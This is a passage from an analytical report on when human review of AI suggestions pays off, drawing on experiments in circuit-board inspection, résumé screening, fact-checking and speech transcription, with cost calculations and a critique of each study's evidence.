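| 1 (175 students) | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
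| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, although the two numbers mean the same thing. The evidence for this is weak. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no accuracy information, in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

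The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, it barely changed them while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was switched off, people who had received advice without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives only modest support for a lasting benefit.

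The warnings at least seem to have done little harm. In the first experiment, people who knew the AI's error rate did about as well as the others on pictures where the AI was right. But the task was easy enough that people could usually see the right answer themselves. On a circuit board crowded with components, a warning might lead an inspector to override more of the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

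People can also know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still follow its mistakes. In the first experiment, the group without accuracy information estimated the error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet it accepted more of the wrong advice than they did. People can't work out from an overall error rate which suggestions to doubt. The AI's mistakes in this experiment all involved the same kind of picture, so a warning that described those pictures might have worked better. Speech annotators could get similarly specific warnings, for example that the software tends to drop quiet repetitions or confuse "fifteen" with "fifty".

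## When human review is worth its cost

Paying workers to check an AI's suggestions is worthwhile only if the errors they correct would have cost more than their time. As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, so an employer may do better by having people check only part of the work.

### The break-even price of an error

The override condition compares the wrong suggestions a worker repairs with the right ones they spoil. With prices added, reviewing an item pays if

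(1 − p) × r_w × V − p × r_c × V > w × t.

- p is the AI's accuracy.
- r_w and r_c are the shares of wrong and right suggestions that the worker overrides.
- V is the cost of one error.
- w is the worker's pay per second, and t is the number of seconds spent on each item.

The first term is the value of the errors the worker catches, the second is the cost of the correct suggestions the worker wrongly changes, and the right-hand side is the cost of the worker's time.

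At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a five-second check costs 4.2 cents. With the override rates that Senoner and colleagues measured at Siemens, checking 1,000 boards gives these results:

| | Score and heatmap | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 13.7 | 63.4 |
| Change in errors | 10.6 fewer | 41.8 more |
| Cost of the worker's time | $41.67 | $41.67 |
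| Error cost at which review breaks even | $3.94 | None |

When workers see heatmaps, human review saves money if an error costs more than about $4. When they see only the score, review loses money however much an error costs, because the workers add errors and the employer also has to pay for their time.

The $4 break-even is very sensitive to how often workers override correct verdicts. If workers with heatmaps had overridden 2.4% of correct verdicts instead of 1.4%, the break-even would have been about $50. A factory that wants to use this formula needs a good estimate of its own rate of such overrides, which requires checking many boards.

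### When a missed defect costs more

A single price for all errors is rarely realistic, since a missed defect usually costs more than a false rejection. If M is the cost of a missed defect and F the cost of a false rejection, review pays if

M × (missed defects prevented) + F × (false rejections prevented) > cost of the worker's time.

Either number of errors prevented can be negative. The table applies this to the 200 boards in the experiment, using error counts calculated from the published rates. These counts differ slightly from those above because of rounding.

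| | AI alone | Score and heatmap | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Good boards rejected | 3 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Worker's time | $0 | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Total cost if M = $4 and F = $4 | $20 | $19 | $62 |
| Total cost if M = $100 and F = $1 | $203 | $209 | $517 |
| Total cost if M = $100 and F = $20 | $260 | $222 | $674 |

A higher cost per missed defect doesn't strengthen the case for review here, because workers with heatmaps missed as many defects as the AI did. Review is worth its cost only if F, the cost of rejecting a good board, is above roughly $3.60. Senoner and colleagues treat rejected boards as scrap, and a scrapped board could easily cost more than that. But if another worker rechecks each rejected board in 30 seconds, F is only about 25 cents and review loses money.

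When the two kinds of error have different costs, review can also be worth paying for even if the reviewer makes more errors than the AI. Suppose the AI misses two defects and rejects three good boards, while an inspector misses one defect and rejects eight good boards. The inspector makes nine errors to the AI's five, but with F at $1, the review pays for itself once a missed defect costs more than $13.33. Different costs can't justify review by the workers who had only the score, because they made more errors of both kinds.

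### Better AI can mean less effort

So far, the override rates have stayed fixed while the AI's accuracy varied. In practice, people may check less carefully when they know the AI is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, sets out a model in which a better AI leads to worse decisions for this reason.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good, and an AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. A number a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is worthless, and it becomes more informative as a rises. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

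P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can follow the AI or check the candidate themselves, which guarantees the right decision. Suppose the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision. The recruiter will then check only when P, the chance that the candidate is good, is between 10% and 90%. With a = 2, a score of 0.85 means P is 85%, so the recruiter checks. With a = 3, the same score means P is 97%, so the recruiter follows the AI and is wrong 3% of the time.

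In this model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when the AI is perfect, but it is lower in between. Still, a recruiter who stops checking when the AI is 97% accurate is making a sensible choice, because checking would take more effort than avoiding the error is worth to them. The employer loses only if an error harms the employer more than it harms the recruiter. This is often the case, which suggests that raising the recruiter's stake in being right would work as well as buying a worse AI.

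Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés for mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

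| AI's accuracy | Right decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The evidence is thin for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that firms may get better results from a lower-quality AI. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.52). The difference in the weighted score is borderline (P = 0.06), and that score also depends on how confident people said they were.

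The difference in time is much clearer, at more than 11 seconds per résumé. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference is better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them put in less effort. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé did not differ significantly.

The bigger problem was that recruiters overrode the AI needlessly. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion, but they were right only 74% of the time. An employer choosing between the two imperfect AIs would do best to use the 85% accurate one and skip the human review.

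The published figure for how often recruiters followed the AI that was right 75% of the time, only about 53% of résumés, is also hard to believe. For the recruiters to be right 75% of the time too, they must have overridden roughly 95% of its wrong suggestions, which is very unlikely for people who are right 72% of the time on their own.

How well this result applies to factory inspection and transcription depends on how much extra effort improves accuracy. A recruiter can study a résumé for another ten seconds and still not know how good the candidate is at maths. But an inspector who looks longer may well find the missing component, and an annotator who replays the audio may hear the right word. Slacking would therefore do more harm in these jobs than it did in the experiment. The incentive to slack is also strong in transcription, because reading a fluent draft is much quicker than listening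 to the audio.

But making the AI worse would be an odd remedy. If the Siemens AI were 90% accurate instead of 97.5%, it would make 20 mistakes on 200 boards instead of 5, and inspectors would have to catch 15 more just to keep the final number of errors the same.

### People miss more when there is less to find

Effort aside, people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites later experiments that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

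Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mostly don't become worse at seeing them. They demand more evidence before reporting one, so misses go up and false alarms usually go down. That is reasonable if all errors cost the same. When 1 board in 100 is defective, an inspector trying to minimize errors should reject a board only if what they see is at least 99 times as likely on a defective board as on a good one. But if a missed defect costs 99 times as much as a false rejection, they should reject a board whenever what they see is at least as likely on a defective board as on a good one. A manager who rewards inspectors for a low error rate, without weighting errors by cost, therefore encourages them to miss expensive defects.

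The effect could easily wipe out the savings from review. Suppose 1 board in 100 is defective and the Siemens error rates otherwise stay the same. On 10,000 boards, the AI alone misses 7 defects and rejects 173 good boards. Workers with heatmaps also miss 7 but reject only about 40 good boards, and their time costs $417. Review then saves money if each false rejection costs more than about $3. If the workers instead missed 30% of defects, they would let through 23 more. At $100 per missed defect (M), review would then save money only if each false rejection cost more than $20.

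This is a pessimistic case. The Siemens workers started from 14% defective boards, not 50%, and a score or heatmap would draw their attention to many of the defects. Caruso and colleagues also describe several recent experiments in which people became stricter only when they learned after each image whether they were right. Inspectors seldom learn that straight away, so the effect may be weaker on a production line.

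Inspectors may also miss targets because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If that is right, shorter stints at the screen might help more than telling inspectors to be less strict.

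According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs, and only one helped. They inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told people how they did, though this also raised false alarms. A factory could do the same with batches of boards known to be defective, and the extra false rejections would be worth it where M is much larger than F.

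*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that when people looked for several kinds of target at once, they did better on each kind the more common it was. So even on a line with plenty of defects, an inspector who sees crooked components all day may overlook the occasional cracked one.

Reviewers look for the AI's mistakes, which become rarer as the AI improves. One in 40 suggestions is wrong at 97.5% accuracy, and one in 1,000 at 99.9%. These experiments did not ask people to look for AI mistakes, but the same thing very likely happens when they do. Even a perfect reviewer is worth less as the AI improves. If each check takes five seconds and reviewers earn $30 an hour, review breaks even when an error costs $1.67 at 97.5% accuracy and about $42 at 99.9%.

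### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

If checking everything costs too much, one option is selective review, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. This saves time and stops people from overriding the AI where it is nearly always right. A larger share of the cases people see will also have something wrong with them. The confidence threshold is hard to choose because people may behave differently once the easy cases are gone.

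Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper last revised in August 2026, offer a way to choose it from a single experiment. The AI states a probability x that the answer is "yes". The probability has to be calibrated, so that among all cases given 80%, about 80% really are "yes". The employer then takes these steps:

1. Show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each value of x. Call this share V(x), which has nothing to do with the V for the cost of an error above.
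2. Work out how often the AI would be right on its own, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
3. Let the AI decide wherever its share is higher than V(x), and send the other cases to people.

The same curve shows how much to tell people about the cases they get. If V(x) curves upwards, the employer should show the exact probability. Otherwise, a vaguer message such as "uncertain" may lead to better decisions, for example because people stop making an effort when they see a number that indicates high confidence.

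All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the AI handles alone. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tried all five.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, while the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right on 62% of the statements that the AI gave a 50% probability of being true, so they improved on the AI there. But they did worse than the AI wherever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The best plan was to automate those cases, which left a little under half of the statements for people.

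In the second stage, 2,000 different people each judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement. The times below are averages over all statements, and statements the AI decided count as zero time.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People, with the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
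| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI on clear cases, people on the rest without the probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI on clear cases, people on the rest with the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of the statements. All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. The largest error was for people who didn't see the AI's probability, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for people too.

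Selective review gave better results than every arrangement in which people decided every statement, and took less than half the human time. It scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone, for 20 seconds of human work per statement. At $30 an hour, that is about $10 for each error avoided. Having people check every statement cost more than twice as much as selective review and gave a worse result than the AI alone.

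Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases made no detectable difference (74.9% versus 74.7%). They learn little from a probability near 50%, so a project could leave it out and save a few seconds.

People in the experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that spending less time did little damage to the quality of people's own information, except on statements that the AI confidently rated false. Overconfidence mattered much more. Correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI's information.

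GPT-4o is an old model now, so the latest version of the paper recalculates the best plan for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. This model alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. The best plan still sends 13.9% of them to people, but that raises accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people decided everything with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures are predictions because they combine the new model's answers with how people behaved in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, so a gain of 0.4 points is hard to trust.

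The cost per error avoided may not rise much, though. If people still spend about 44 seconds on each statement they receive, avoiding an error costs roughly $13, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. With selective review, people check fewer statements as the AI improves, while the cost of checking every statement stays the same.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Under selective review, nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. If the AI is calibrated, 5% of the cases it rates at 95% are wrong, and they all go through because the system can't detect these errors by itself. Selective review can still be the better choice. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw high-confidence cases changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

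In inspection, this makes it important which cases people check. Having them check only the boards that the AI flags would save money, but it can't reduce the number of missed defects. At Siemens, they would have checked 29 boards out of 200, at a cost of $1.21 instead of $8.33, and workers with heatmaps would have cleared nearly all of the 3 false alarms. But they would never have seen the 2 defective boards that the AI passed. And since they tended to approve about 2 of the boards that the AI had rightly flagged, missed defects might have risen from 2 to nearly 4. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know that nine in ten of their boards are defective would be more reluctant to approve one.

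To catch defects the AI missed, people have to check boards it passed. Boards that only just passed are the natural place to start, but this works only if the boards with missed defects scored close to the pass mark, such as 91 rather than 99.

Checking every board the AI passes is expensive. If 1 board in 100 is defective, the AI would pass about 9,700 boards, 7 of them defective. An inspector would look at roughly 1,400 boards for each defective one, which takes almost two hours and costs $58. If M, the cost of a missed defect, is $100, checking pays only if the inspector recognises more than 58% of these defects, even before counting the cost of any good boards they reject. It is far from certain that an inspector would reach that rate when defects are so rare.

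Having people review a random sample of the automated cases is cheaper. It won't catch many errors, but it shows whether the AI's probabilities are still accurate. Agarwal and colleagues note that an employer can recalibrate an AI using cases whose true answers are known. A new supplier or a change in the lighting could make an old calibration wrong, and without a sample the factory might learn of the problem only from its customers.

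### Choosing which speech to correct

Transcripts suit selective review because most words in a good draft are right, and much of the cost of correction is listening to them. *Transcribing Against Time* describes software that picks the parts worth correcting within a fixed amount of time. It divides the draft into segments of up to 20 words and makes two estimates for each:

- how many errors a person would remove, based on the speech recognition system's confidence in each word
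- how many seconds the correction would take, starting from a rough guess of two seconds plus one second per word

The software then looks for the set of segments that removes the most errors in the time available. It does this by giving each segment the score

errors removed − λ × seconds needed,

and raising λ until the chosen segments fit the budget. In money terms, λ is the worker's pay per second divided by the value of correcting one error. At $30 an hour and 10 cents an error, a segment is worth correcting if it yields at least one correction every 12 seconds.

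The fixed two seconds are the time a person needs to find their place. They make it inefficient to correct single doubtful words, so the software tends to select short phrases instead. As the person works, the software updates its time estimates using the actual times and chooses the remaining segments again.

Twelve people tried this on four TED talks, with 20 minutes for each talk. The drafts had initial word error rates (WER) of 11.5% to 36.7%. People lowered the WER by an average of 8.2 points when the software updated its choice of segments as they worked, and by 7.1 points when it chose all the segments at the start, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.18). Among the slower half of the participants, whom the initial guess fitted badly, the reductions were 5.9 and 4.1 points, a significant difference (P = 0.027). The benefit seemed greatest on the best drafts, where a randomly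 chosen segment would probably contain few errors.

Participants corrected selected segments under both methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort selection saves compared with working through a talk from the beginning. In a simulation, selection removed far more errors in the same time, but the simulation assumed that people correct every word perfectly. Among the real participants, the share of edits that improved the transcript ranged from 29% to 85%, so some people would gain more from listening more carefully than from a better choice of segments.

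Confident mistakes are also a problem when people use confidence scores to choose which speech segments to review. A wrong word with a high score makes its segment look correct, and a word missing from the draft has no score. This selection therefore tends to skip the fluent substitutions and deletions that editors already find hardest to notice.

A newer approach tries to use each human correction more than once. In *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets*, presented in August 2025, Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues applied it to recordings of companies' earnings calls, where the same names recur. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed each call, and GPT-4o picked out ten sentences likely to contain misspelled names. A person corrected those sentences, and GPT-4o applied the corrections to the rest of the call. People would correct only about 5% of a call this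 way.

| | WER | F1 score for names |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's draft | 11.05% | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o corrects the draft alone | 11.80% | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o extends corrections of ten sentences | 10.92% | 92.4 |

Human corrections substantially raised the F1 score for names. For example, they changed "Collado" in the draft to "Collazo", the name the speaker said. Without human corrections, GPT-4o made the transcript worse overall because it also changed correct words.

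The gain on other words is small. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of at least 10% in both measures, but its results show that WER fell by only about 1%, or 3% with a different way of choosing the sentences. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech would have between 12 and 31 fewer errors out of about 1,000. That might be enough for a company that wants to search its calls for names, but a project that needs accurate transcripts for training or testing would still have to correct the remaining errors.

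Johnson and colleagues also assumed an ideal annotator: they took the corrections from existing reference transcripts, so their results don't account for annotator mistakes or the time the work takes. A real annotator who misspelled a name could spread the error through the whole call. Names that didn't appear in the chosen sentences usually stayed wrong.

GPT-4o sometimes added text that nobody had said, which raised the word error rate (WER) to 182% in one test. The researchers therefore restored the original draft wherever GPT-4o changed a passage by more than 25%. That rule stops the worst failures, but it would miss a single wrong name in a ten-sentence passage.
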